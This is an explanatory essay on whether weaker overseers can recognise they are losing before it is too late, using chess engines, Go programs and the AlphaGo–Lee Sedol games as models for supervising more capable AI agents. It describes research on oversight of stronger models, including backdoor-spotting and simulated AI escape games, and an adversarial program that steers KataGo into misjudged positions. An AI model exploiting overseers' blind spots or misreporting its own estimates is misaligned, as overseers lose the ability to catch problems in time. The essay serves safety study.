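# Can weaker overseers tell they are losing before the outcome is decided?

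## What does losing before the outcome is decided mean?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how weaker judges, whether people or AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The term's meaning has shifted slightly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making limited human attention go far enough in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper also finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production.

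Supervision gets harder when the system is carrying out a long plan. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents that break a goal into sub-goals and choose their own actions with little supervision. A supervisor who plans less well than the agent may not see where a series of reasonable-looking steps is leading. Waiting for the result is risky because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, undoing an agent's work may be impossible once it has taken consequential and irreversible actions. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. When the overseer notices a problem also matters, because an intervention that would work at step 20 of a plan may do nothing at step 200.

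Board games make it possible to measure when a side is losing, because a strong program can score every position up to the final result. The overseer is the person or AI system, usually the weaker party, that must judge how things stand and can still intervene. A reference evaluator is a stronger judge used as the best available standard of who is winning, such as a chess engine (a program that plays chess and scores positions). The comparison with games holds even when an AI agent is not anyone's opponent. The overseer of an agent is "losing" when the chance of an acceptable result is falling.

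### Lost in theory, lost in practice, known to be lost

With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw. For positions with few pieces, computers have worked out which. Ken Thompson did this early on for king and queen against king and rook, and *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) explains the method. The program generates all 1.9 million legal positions and marks those in which one side is already mated. It steps back one move to find the positions from which a player can give mate at once, then finds those in which every legal move leads to one of these, and keeps working backwards. The side with the queen wins more than 90 percent of the positions, and the longest win takes 31 moves. A position is lost under perfect play when a solved-endgame table of this kind marks it as lost, regardless of who is playing.

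In practice, the outcome depends a good deal on the players. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, describes two games from the late 1970s in which Thompson's machine Belle played the losing side, with the rook, against the grandmaster Walter Browne. A perfect player could have succeeded in 31 moves from the start of either game. In the first, Browne failed to do so within the 50 moves that the rules allow, and Belle claimed a draw. After exhaustive preparation, he won the second exactly on move 50. More generally, Jansen writes in *Using Knowledge About the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* that a player can beat the theoretical result only if the opponent makes a mistake that the player can exploit.

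The chance of such a mistake depends on who is playing. In Haworth's model, a winning player of competence c chooses a move that leaves the win a moves away with probability proportional to a^(−c). At c = 0 the player moves at random, and as c grows, play approaches perfection. Haworth puts Browne at roughly c = 20. A player of that competence, choosing between a move that leaves the win 20 moves away and one that leaves it 21 moves away, picks the better move about 2.7 times as often as the worse. Small slips add up over 50 moves. "Lost in practice" is therefore always a probability, specific to a particular pair of players. The chess blog post *How Lost is a Losing Position?* reports that amateurs who were down by about a rook in slow online league games still scored around 20 percent.

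Perfect play is also a poor standard for judging when a game is decided. In antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces, a very large computer search showed that White can force a win by opening with the king's pawn one square. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, points out that the necessary lookahead is beyond human players, who still play over 300,000 games a month. Warning Black after that first move would therefore be correct but useless.

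The interval that matters here is the stretch of play in which a position is lost and the player does not know it. Thompson once illustrated this with a parable, which Friedel retells with Garry Kasparov as the player. Kasparov plays God, goes two pawns up, wins a further piece, and is sure he needs only technique to win. God, who has solved chess, remarks that the game is a draw, and some moves later says in astonishment that it has become a win for Black. Kasparov still thinks he is attacking, and God's moves look incomprehensible to him, but the position slowly turns and Kasparov is mated.

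### Timing a warning

Measuring that interval requires a threshold for win probability, which is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that a given side will win from the current position. In an invented 60-move game that the overseer eventually loses, the threshold could be 0.25. This value is arbitrary, but it has to be the same for both judges.

| Move | Reference evaluator's win probability for the overseer | Overseer's own estimate | Event |
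|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Level start |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.20 | False alarm |
| 17 | 0.23 | 0.45 | Brief dip; the opponent slips and the position recovers |
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | Turning point |
| 37 | 0.12 | 0.22 | Recognition |
| 42 | 0.07 | 0.15 | Point of no return |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Loss |

The turning point is the first moment when the reference evaluator's estimate of the overseer's win probability falls below the threshold and stays there. Move 17 is not the turning point because the position later recovered. The turning point can therefore be identified only after later moves confirm it. Recognition is the moment when the overseer's own stated estimate crosses the same threshold. The overseer's warning at move 9 does not count as recognition because it was a false alarm, meaning a warning given when the overseer's position was neither lost nor worsening.

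The point of no return is the last moment at which a warning could still change the result, given the help available to the overseer. Suppose the overseer can hand the game to a grandmaster at any time. An experimenter could find the point of no return by replaying the game from each move with the grandmaster in charge. Suppose move 42 is the last move from which the grandmaster can save the game. If the turning point was move 24 and the overseer recognised the trouble at move 37, the detection lag, which is the number of moves from the turning point to recognition, is 13. The lead time, which is the number of moves from recognition to the point of no return, is 5. Together they cover the 18 moves during which the game was going wrong but the grandmaster could still have saved it.

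If the overseer had not noticed until move 46, the lag would be 22 moves and the lead time −4, so the warning would have come too late. Lead time can also turn negative without any change in the overseer. If the only help available were a single hint, the point of no return might fall at move 30, and recognition at move 37 would come seven moves too late.

The question is whether the overseer recognizes that they are losing before the point of no return. An overseer who declared every position lost would always pass that test, so any answer must also count false alarms. The same terms apply to AI agents, with steps in place of moves. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps from its first action on a task to the final result, and an overseer's warning comes at some point in that sequence.

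### From engine scores to probabilities

Chess engines do not traditionally report win probabilities. They score positions in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so that −100 means a disadvantage worth about one pawn. When researchers plot players' average results against these scores, the points fall almost perfectly on an S-shaped logistic curve, as *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports. The free chess server Lichess uses such a curve to convert the scores of Stockfish, the strongest engine:

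win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A score of 0 gives 50 percent, −100 gives about 41 percent, −300 about 25 percent and −500 about 14 percent. The threshold of 0.25 in the invented game thus corresponds to a deficit of about three pawns. A raw centipawn loss is hard to interpret because its effect on the percentage depends on the starting score. Dropping from 0 to −300 lowers the percentage by 25 points, while dropping from −600 to −900 lowers it by only about six, because the game was already nearly lost.

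Because chess games can end in draws, the usual measure is expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, as set out in the University at Buffalo's lecture notes *Value and Points Expectation* (2025). The notes also raise the problem that expected score depends on whose games are used to estimate it. Lichess fitted its curve to games among players rated 2300 on its own scale. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* finds a steeper curve for grandmasters, with an expected score of about 32 percent at an evaluation of −100, instead of 41 percent. Stockfish's developers now tie their scale to games between equally strong engines, so that an advantage of one pawn means a 50 percent chance of an outright win. Engine scores are therefore an imperfect standard for human games, though still far better than the players' own opinions.

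### What a weaker player expects before the first move

All these curves assume evenly matched players, and an overseer of a more capable system is not evenly matched. Chess measures the mismatch with Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo. The Elo gap is the difference between two players' ratings, and it fixes the expected score of the weaker one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

A rating gap of 200 points gives the weaker side an expected score of about 24 percent. At 400 points the odds are ten to one, so the weaker side's expected score is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists 8 percent. Pav checked the formula on 4.1 million Lichess games and found that underdogs won slightly more often than their ratings implied, perhaps because ratings are noisy, or because players who seek out stronger opponents know that their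 own rating is too low. The formula stops being informative when the gap is very large. Stockfish's developers call it almost impossible to rate the engine on a human scale, since a human would first have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In their experiments, a "Guard" model tries to stop a "Houdini" model, typically a more capable one, in four games. They then estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, allowing a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps. The estimates are 51.7 percent for judging a debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for spotting a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape from an AI company. A gap in general ability evidently reduces success much more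 in some tasks than in others. But these percentages don't measure whether, or when, a losing Guard detected that it was losing.

That omission matters because, even before the first move, a much weaker player expects to lose and is right to. With the earlier threshold of 0.25, an overseer who is 400 points weaker starts below it, since an honest estimate at move 1 is 0.09. If the reference evaluator also allows for the ratings, the turning point and recognition both fall on the first move. The detection lag is then zero, a perfect result that the overseer can achieve without looking at the board.

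Even an overseer who looks will have trouble showing it in a single overall number. Pav models the log odds as a sum of one term for the rating gap and others for the pieces on the board. Adding log odds is the same as multiplying odds, and multiplying the odds from the Lichess curve by those from the Elo formula gives a rough picture.

| Engine score for the weaker side | Chance between equal players | Chance if rated 400 points lower |
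|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| −100 | 41% | 6% |
| −300 | 25% | 3% |
| −500 | 14% | 2% |

A slide to −300 halves a player's chances against an equal opponent, and the estimate moves by 25 points. The same slide cuts a weaker player's chances by about two thirds, but the estimate moves by only six points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

One remedy is to judge the position alone by asking what chance this side would have if two equal players took over. The centipawn curve gives the reference evaluator's estimate, and the overseer can make its own. Another remedy is to even the chances with an odds game, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing. *Sliding Scale Problems* (2018) estimates that for players rated around 2000, 150 Elo points are worth about one pawn. At that rate, a 400-point gap is worth between two and three pawns, a little less than the traditional value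 of a knight. This fits data scientist Chris Goldammer's finding, cited in *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, that a player who is a knight down against someone rated 400 points lower still scores at least half the points. The exchange rate between Elo points and pawns varies with the level of play, so the odds need adjusting for each pair of players.

Noticing must therefore mean that the overseer's estimate responds to what happens on the board. Suppose the same unequal players play two games. In one, the weaker side holds a level position until move 50, and in the other, its position has collapsed by move 24. At move 30, an overseer who can see the difference will give a different estimate for each game, while one who only remembers the ratings will give the weaker side a 9 percent chance of winning in both. The second overseer will still be right to predict defeat in about ten games out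 of eleven.

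## Why might a weaker player miss a loss in progress?

A player can study the board at every move and still not notice that they are losing. The simplest explanation is that the damage is more moves ahead than the player can calculate.

### Losses beyond the horizon

A chess program searches a limited number of turns ahead, then scores the resulting positions with a formula that mostly counts pieces. If the formula misses a threat in those positions, the threat has no influence on the program's choice of move. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973).

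Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), contains a small example, which Friedel (2020) retells in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, another pawn advances and traps it. A program searching three half-moves ahead finds this, then finds an alternative in which White first pushes a pawn to e5. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search ends there, just before Black's other pawn can trap the bishop. The program therefore counts the bishop as saved and only a pawn as lost. One move later the threat is still there, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

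The program in this example detected the loss but later stopped detecting it. A short horizon can therefore delay a correct warning, and it can also replace that warning with false confidence.

The delay is easy to work out in the simplest case. Suppose a mistake leads by force to the loss of a piece L half-moves later, and the player always looks d half-moves ahead. The player notices once the remaining distance has shrunk to d, so:

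detection lag = L − d half-moves

With L = 12 and d = 4, the player notices the loss eight half-moves after the mistake, a lag of four moves by each side. An opponent who looks D half-moves ahead can plan such losses up to D half-moves in advance, so the lag can reach D − d. If a wider Elo gap means a bigger difference in lookahead, it also means a longer lag. Each delaying exchange, like the pawn push in Berliner's example, adds two half-moves to the lag.

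Searching slightly deeper helps only a little. An early remedy extended the program's preferred line by two half-moves to check whether the danger had really passed, but Berliner pointed out that this reveals only threats that take a single move to carry out.

How far people calculate depends largely on the position, according to *Depth of Satisficing*. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) model players who settle for a move that looks good enough, and find that this fits hundreds of millions of real chess moves better than a model in which players pick the best move they can see. Their experiments also show that complexity makes people misperceive how good an option is. A human overseer therefore probably looks less far ahead when the position seems calm, and judges it less reliably when it is complicated.

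An Elo gap also doesn't have to come from a difference in lookahead. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) describes how Stockfish, when set to play at a lower rating, compares several candidate moves at shallow depth and adds a random bias that can favour a weaker one. An engine that blunders at random may rate its position as worse on its next turn, while a person with the same rating might take ten moves to notice a similar mistake. The same rating gap can therefore produce very different delays in detecting a mistake, which makes a weakened engine a poor stand-in for a human overseer.

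### Search traps

Some mistakes lose the game almost at once. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a level-k search trap if the player's last move lets the opponent force a win in k half-moves, whatever the player does. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins. A player who could make such a mistake on the current move is "at risk". An exhaustive search k + 1 half-moves deep always reveals this risk.

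Such traps are common in chess. The researchers examined positions from 200 grandmaster games after 15, 31, 47 and 63 half-moves, looking for traps up to level 5. After 47 half-moves, the player to move was at risk in roughly 12 percent of the games. In games that mixed random moves with an engine's choices, the figure reached 15 percent.

They then tested a search method called UCT, which had recently transformed computer Go. UCT samples many continuations, devotes more of its effort to the promising ones, and averages the results. Averaging can bury a trap. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which 29 leave the player slightly better off, at +0.1, and one wins by force for the opponent, at −1. The plain average is about +0.06, but the true value is −1, because a competent opponent will choose the one reply that wins. UCT gradually shifts its effort towards the opponent's better replies,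 but it may do so far too slowly. The researchers gave it as much computation as an exhaustive search needed to find the trap, and on four example boards it produced these estimates:

| Level of trap | UCT's estimate for its preferred move | UCT's estimate for the move into the trap | True value of the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
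| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

In level-5 and level-7 traps, UCT rated the fatal move almost as highly as its preferred one. Starting UCT inside the trap with ten times the computation corrected the estimate at level 3, but not reliably at the deeper levels. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70 percent of its time exploring positions deeper than the win.

Traps shorten lead time more than they lengthen detection lag. A level-5 trap ends the game within five half-moves, so the player can't remain unaware for long. But if the opponent plays the win correctly, even a perfect helper who takes over after the mistake cannot save the game. The point of no return comes before the turning point, so a warning given once the position has turned is always too late. The warning would have to come a move earlier, while the player is only at risk. If about one grandmaster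 position in eight carries such a risk, and grandmasters avoid most of the traps, nearly all of these warnings will be false alarms.

Ramanujan and colleagues treat a trap as dangerous only if the opponent can work out the win, and stronger players can work out longer wins. As the Elo gap grows, the weaker player should therefore fall into more and deeper traps. The lag in each case should still be shorter than the forced win.

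Some traps are less drastic and leave more time for help. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same researchers, defines a soft trap as a mistake that lets the opponent force a significant advantage, such as extra material. It counted positions where searches two and eight half-moves deep disagreed markedly about the value of the best move, and found at least one in 26 of 50 grandmaster games. In one example, Black is in check and the shallow search recommends the natural king move into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook, and Black has to give up at least a rook and queen for a queen. The deeper search finds a quiet pawn move that prevents this, as do quick playouts between two weak programs.

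### Leads that look small

Go players place stones to surround territory, and an advantage usually builds up over many moves. Ramanujan and colleagues consider sudden traps highly unlikely in Go. A player can still miss a loss, because a winning opponent doesn't need a large lead.

Suppose a program that is ahead can choose between two moves. The safe one wins by one point 99 times in 100 and otherwise loses by one point. The ambitious one wins by 20 points 90 times in 100 and otherwise loses by ten. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the safe move, even though its average margin is about one point, compared with 17 for the ambitious move. An opponent who counts territory then sees a deficit of only one point, despite having just a one percent chance of winning.

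DeepMind's program AlphaGo tried to maximize its chance of winning rather than its margin, as its developer Demis Hassabis explained after it beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that a program that averaged scores instead would play worse, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

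Some of the points that a winning program gives away don't make its win any safer. *SAI* (2019) notes that a win probability close to 0 or 1 no longer separates the best moves from inferior ones, so the program may play loosely. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, describes a partial remedy. KataGo's search maximises the sum of a term for winning and a smaller term for the score, partly to make the program more useful to people analysing their games. The score term levels off for large leads, so KataGo gains little by taking risks to win by an enormous margin.

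The wider the Elo gap, the longer an overseer who judges by counting territory takes to notice that the game has been decided. The stronger player secures the win earlier but has no more reason to build a visible lead, so the game looks close for longer afterward. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that Lee Sedol's chances might have been falling steadily in his 2016 match against AlphaGo while the boards looked even. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the close scores might instead be a quirk of its search algorithm. An overseer could reduce the lag by asking how much of the board is still in dispute, because a one-point lead that is slim on move 80 may be decisive on move 250.

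### Steering into misjudged positions

Every player misjudges some kinds of position. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) examines a game that Stockfish 8, playing Black, lost to DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero had given up a pawn, and its evaluation showed more than enough compensation. Stockfish 8 scored itself slightly ahead at critical moments, by 0.12 of a pawn in one position and by 0.38 after its 23rd move. Stockfish 12 and 14 score the first position as exactly level.

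Weaker players reach positions they misjudge more often than chance would suggest, because they choose half of the moves. Berliner observed that when a faulty analysis produces a better score than the correct one, a program chooses the faulty one. Anyone who always picks the move that looks best will tend to pick moves they overrate. An overseer watching a game between two others is less affected by this, unless the overseer shares the losing player's blind spots.

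An opponent can also aim for such positions deliberately. Friedel describes a lost endgame in which White could still draw against a popular chess computer of 1983 by not capturing a doomed knight. The computer kept sacrificing pawns to postpone the knight's loss until it had too little material left to win. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* reports that grandmasters now do something similar to each other by choosing slightly inferior lines that are unfamiliar and harder for a human opponent to handle, and that some developers tune chess engines to exploit human errors.

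The most extreme example comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, using KataGo's own neural network to predict its replies. The program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97 percent of its games when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and often that estimate fell sharply only one move before the capture.

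Human amateurs can beat the program that defeats KataGo. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the program's game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

The Elo gap predicts very little about detection lag here. KataGo is far stronger than the amateurs who beat the program attacking it, yet it missed its own loss to that program for almost the whole game. The lag depends on whether the opponent knows where the player's judgement fails. Practice on the difficult positions helps, but not permanently. KataGo's developers added some of these positions to its training, and the attacking program's wins against one new version dropped to none in 50 games. After further training, the attacking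 program won 47 percent of games against a similarly retrained KataGo that was searching more deeply.

### Is judging as hard as playing?

There is a simple argument that a weak player must also be a weak judge. Someone who could judge every position perfectly would never throw away a win or a draw, because they could judge the position each legal move leads to and choose a move that keeps the result. So anyone who throws away a win or a draw must be misjudging some positions.

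Yudkowsky argues that human professionals could not find AlphaGo's moves, and often could not see why they were strong even after AlphaGo had played them. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who would not know enough about heat to see that it would cool a house. Familiar rules of thumb can make a loss even harder to see. Go players traditionally regard stones on the second line from the edge as a path to defeat. DeepMind describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones there, a choice most players would reject instantly, and then built a winning advantage.

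Some positions are harder to judge than to play. Berliner gives an endgame in which White, a pawn ahead, wins by walking the king around the side of the board. Finding that plan is relatively simple, but Berliner calls deciding whether such a position is a win or a draw "far more difficult". If each side had one more pawn, blocking each other on the b-file, this win would become a draw.

But the argument from perfect judgement doesn't show that a weaker player will miss a loss in progress. Playing well requires noticing small differences between moves, perhaps between win probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, while giving a useful warning only requires noticing that the probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.24. A player whose judgement is too imprecise to avoid many small errors could still recognise their combined effect.

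Checking a winning line is also often easier than finding one. Berliner gives the example of a combination that a former world champion played while facing 20 opponents at once, which begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in checkmate 19 half-moves later. The line is easy to follow because the defender has few choices, but it is hard to suspect that a mate might be there at all. If the defender had only one legal reply at each of the nine turns, there would be a single line to check, whereas 30 plausible replies at each turn would produce about 20 trillion. Checking is therefore easy when the winning moves are forcing, and hopeless when the advantage builds slowly and the defender is free to do almost anything.

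Even when one of several proposed solutions is correct, the method for choosing among them can miss it. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players with different styles and gave them 200 hard chess puzzles. At least one player found the solution in 69 percent of the puzzles, but the method for selecting among their answers chose a correct one in only 60 percent.

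If judging is as hard as playing, detection lag should grow with the Elo gap in every kind of game. If checking is easier than playing, the lag should grow mainly in quiet positions and stay short, whatever the gap, when the loss follows from a forcing line that someone shows the overseer. But an opponent has no reason to point out the winning line, so a player without help has to suspect a problem before having anything to check.

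### A blocked position that Stockfish misjudges

The stronger player is not always the better judge of a position. A blog post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, gives an example. White has extra pieces, but a wall of blocked pawns keeps them from getting at anything. White can move its rooks around and offer them for capture, and Black can ignore them and keep moving the king. A person who has just learned the game can see that neither side will make progress, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. The evaluation changes only when someone plays the moves out far enough for the search to reach the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

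This is the horizon effect again, at a depth no search can cover. The human reasons that nothing can ever change instead of calculating 100 half-moves. Chess players call this kind of defensive set-up a fortress. A commenter on the post explains that the flaw persists because every change to Stockfish is tested in games against earlier versions, and fortresses are too rare to justify the added complexity of detecting them.

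Zahavy and colleagues tested chess engines on 53 positions, mostly fortresses and blocked positions, including two by the physicist Roger Penrose. With two minutes per position, Stockfish 8 evaluated about 30 percent of them correctly, Stockfish 15 about 42 percent, and Crystal 4.1 54 percent. People can solve most such puzzles. A small version of AlphaZero improved from 4 percent to 96 percent after practising from the positions without being shown the answers. It got 88 percent right when it had practised on other variations of the same position, but only 12 percent when one of Penrose's positions and all its variations were new to it. The engines lacked experience of such positions, and what AlphaZero learned from practice carried over only to closely related ones.

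The blog post's claim that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, does no better in these positions is too broad. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which a version of Leela built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. The paper's largest network gave that position a 76 percent chance of a draw. In another game, the same network's evaluation slightly favored Leela when Stockfish's evaluation showed no sign of trouble. Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, despite a search of hundreds of millions of positions, and Leela won.

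Mistakes like these affect measurements of detection lag because the reference evaluator is usually an engine. Suppose a human defender reaches a fortress and correctly judges it a draw, but Stockfish scores the position as lost. Until Stockfish's search reaches the 50-move limit, the data will wrongly include a turning point and count the defender as having missed it. A second engine of a different design would catch some of these errors, and playing the position out would catch more.

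## What did Go professionals notice while AlphaGo was winning?

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and claims territory by surrounding areas of the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, counting a few points White receives for moving second.

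In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships, and won four. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the games had no handicap, White received 7.5 points, and each player had two hours followed by three 60-second overtime periods. AlphaGo continuously estimated its chances of winning. DeepMind's staff could see this estimate but the public could not, so professionals commenting live had to judge the games from the board alone.

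DeepMind published some of the estimates that September, in commentaries by Fan Hui, who had played AlphaGo the previous October, and two higher-ranked professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) describes these as the program's real-time assessments, so hindsight did not affect them.

### Game 5, move by move

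Lee had won game 4 two days earlier and asked to play Black in the last game because he had already won as White. *Game 5*, by Fan, Gu and Zhou, gives AlphaGo's estimate of its percentage chance of winning at six different moves, and Fan describes how Lee looked during the game. Subtracting each estimate from 100 gives Lee's estimated chance.

| Move | AlphaGo's estimate for itself | Chance left for Lee | Fan's description of Lee |
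|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | 44% | Has sighed and played on |
| 50 | – | – | Grim, sighing heavily |
| 59 | "barely changed" | – | From "hell to paradise" |
| 68 | above 70% | below 30% | Pleased |
| 80 | 76% | 24% | Suddenly realises his plight soon afterwards |
| 90 | 84% | 16% | Has tried to reduce White's area and made things worse |
| 106 | 86% | 14% | Trying everything to get back into the game |
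| 144 | 92% | 8% | Looking for any opportunity |
| 280 | – | – | Resigns |

Lee's bad moment around move 50 came from a fight on the left side. Fan writes that the game would be over immediately if a group of white stones there escaped, and many live commentators had already found a problem for Black. Then AlphaGo made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that left its own group dead. Fan wondered whether the program had blundered, as it had in game 4. He checked the data and found that the estimate had hardly changed.

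The dead stones turned out to be useful. A white move at the bottom of the board, which would have failed earlier, now worked because of the changes on the left. By move 68 White had a large profit at the bottom and a strong wall facing the centre, and Black was shut into the corner. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had passed 70 percent, while Lee was still pleased with the stones he had captured.

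Lee's mood therefore changed most when AlphaGo's estimate was nearly flat, and stayed high while the estimate rose. He was responding to the part of the board that was easiest to count. Captured stones are immediately worth a definite number of points, while the value of a wall facing the centre depends on how both sides play later.

Lee's experience in game 4 may have made this worse. Fan thought Lee looked as if he sensed another sudden reversal. In Google's record, Michael Redmond, an American commentator and the only Westerner to reach the top professional rank, said after the game that AlphaGo's move 48 was an apparent mistake, similar to the one in game 4. AlphaGo really had collapsed two days before, so Lee and Redmond had good reason to look for a second collapse.

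Lee's comfort hurt him at move 79, when he had a group of stones inside White's area and could either run for the centre or turn back and secure a small living space. He turned back. Fan believes Lee would have run in perhaps nine games out of ten from the same position, and mainly blames the sense of superiority Lee got from his gains on the left. AlphaGo's analysis also favoured running, which would have left Black in some danger but kept the result open. After White's reply, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was 76 percent.

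An overseer who has not noticed a problem keeps making decisions, and may choose caution because everything seems to be going well. The definition of detection lag leaves out the harm those decisions can do.

### How late was Lee?

At move 80, AlphaGo gave Lee a 24 percent chance of winning, so the turning point came no later than that move under the 0.25 threshold from the invented game. Fan says Lee realised he was losing between moves 80 and 90. Counting from move 80, the detection lag was between one and ten moves.

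A threshold of 0.30 gives a longer lag. Lee's chance had fallen below that by move 68 at the latest, so the lag was at least 13 moves, and at most 22 if the crossing came exactly at move 68. Every stone counts as a move in Go, so 13 to 22 moves is roughly seven to eleven turns for Lee. The longer lag fits Fan's account better, since White made its large profit between moves 60 and 68, when Lee was pleased. But a change of five percentage points in an arbitrary threshold shouldn't matter this much, and it does only because the published estimates are so far apart.

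The lead time depends on what help Lee could have had. He had none, so if move 79 was his last real chance, he noticed between two and eleven moves too late. If a player as strong as AlphaGo could have taken over Black's stones, and the estimates hold for a game between equals, that player would have won about 24 percent of the time from move 80, 16 percent from move 90 and 8 percent from move 144. Waiting from move 80 to move 90 would have cut the chance of winning by a third. Lee was also running short of time to act on what he had noticed, with 46 minutes left on his clock at move 90 and none by move 150.

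All of this evidence comes from one game. Lee never stated a probability, and Fan inferred Lee's state of mind from sighs and expressions, in a commentary written when everyone knew the result. Fan concedes that such readings are uncertain. At move 29 he saw Lee's hands shaking and could not tell whether it was from stress or excitement. AlphaGo's estimates are also limited as evidence because it was evaluating a game it was playing.

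### The commentators and the player

The professionals watching were worse than Lee at telling who was ahead. After game 5, Redmond still found it difficult to say when AlphaGo had been ahead or behind, and described "a close game throughout". According to Google's account, commentators also went back and forth about who was ahead. But AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had reached 92 percent at move 144, with almost half of the game's 280 moves still to come. The score was close, as Redmond said, but a small lead was enough for AlphaGo to win.

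Something similar had happened in game 1. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, watched it beside DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and the researcher David Silver. Chouard (2016) recalls in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* that about three hours in, Hassabis passed a phone to Google executives, who smiled as they read it. Towards the end, Redmond still called the game "very close" while Hassabis shook his head. Lee resigned three and a half hours in. The people in that room knew the likely result up to half an hour before the public commentators did.

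AlphaGo's programmers could tell it was winning because they could see its estimate of its chances, not because they were better at Go. NPR (2016) reports that they admit they aren't good enough players to test the program's weaknesses. Reading the stronger party's estimate takes an overseer little effort, but it works as a warning only if the stronger party reports the estimate honestly and the estimate is right.

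In Game 2, Lee Sedol and the commentators seem to have judged the game differently. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident from the midway point, although the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Lee told the press conference that he had not felt he was leading at any point in the game.

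Lee may have sensed what the commentators missed. A player spends hours looking for continuations that work, so he can notice them becoming scarce in a way that someone explaining the game to an audience can't. But a player who thinks the game is level also doesn't feel that he is leading, and Lee made his remark after he had lost. He said something similar after game 1, that an early mistake had burdened him throughout, but American Go E-Journal (2016) also quotes him as saying that he "never imagined" he would lose. Neither remark shows when he began to think he was losing.

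In Google's record of game 2, Yoo Changhyuk, another professional of the highest rank, gave a different diagnosis. He thought that Lee had played safe, entered the endgame, and then lost through mistakes made in overtime. If AlphaGo's confidence from the midway point was justified, Yoo placed the decisive errors far too late, even after seeing the whole game. For an overseer, this may be worse than missing a loss in progress, because someone who misplaces the turning point afterwards will learn to watch the wrong part of the next game.

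It's also possible that Yoo was right and AlphaGo was confident too early. In that case, Lee's errors turned a likely win for AlphaGo into a certain one. One game can't show which explanation is correct, because both are consistent with an estimate of 70 or 80 percent followed by a win. Telling them apart would take many games from the same midgame position.

### AlphaGo's own late recognition

In game 4, AlphaGo was the one slow to detect that it was losing. It held a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee, playing White, found a move at 78 that the commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to Hassabis's posts, quoted by NPR, AlphaGo still estimated its chances of winning at about 70 percent at move 79, and the estimate fell suddenly at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after 180 moves.

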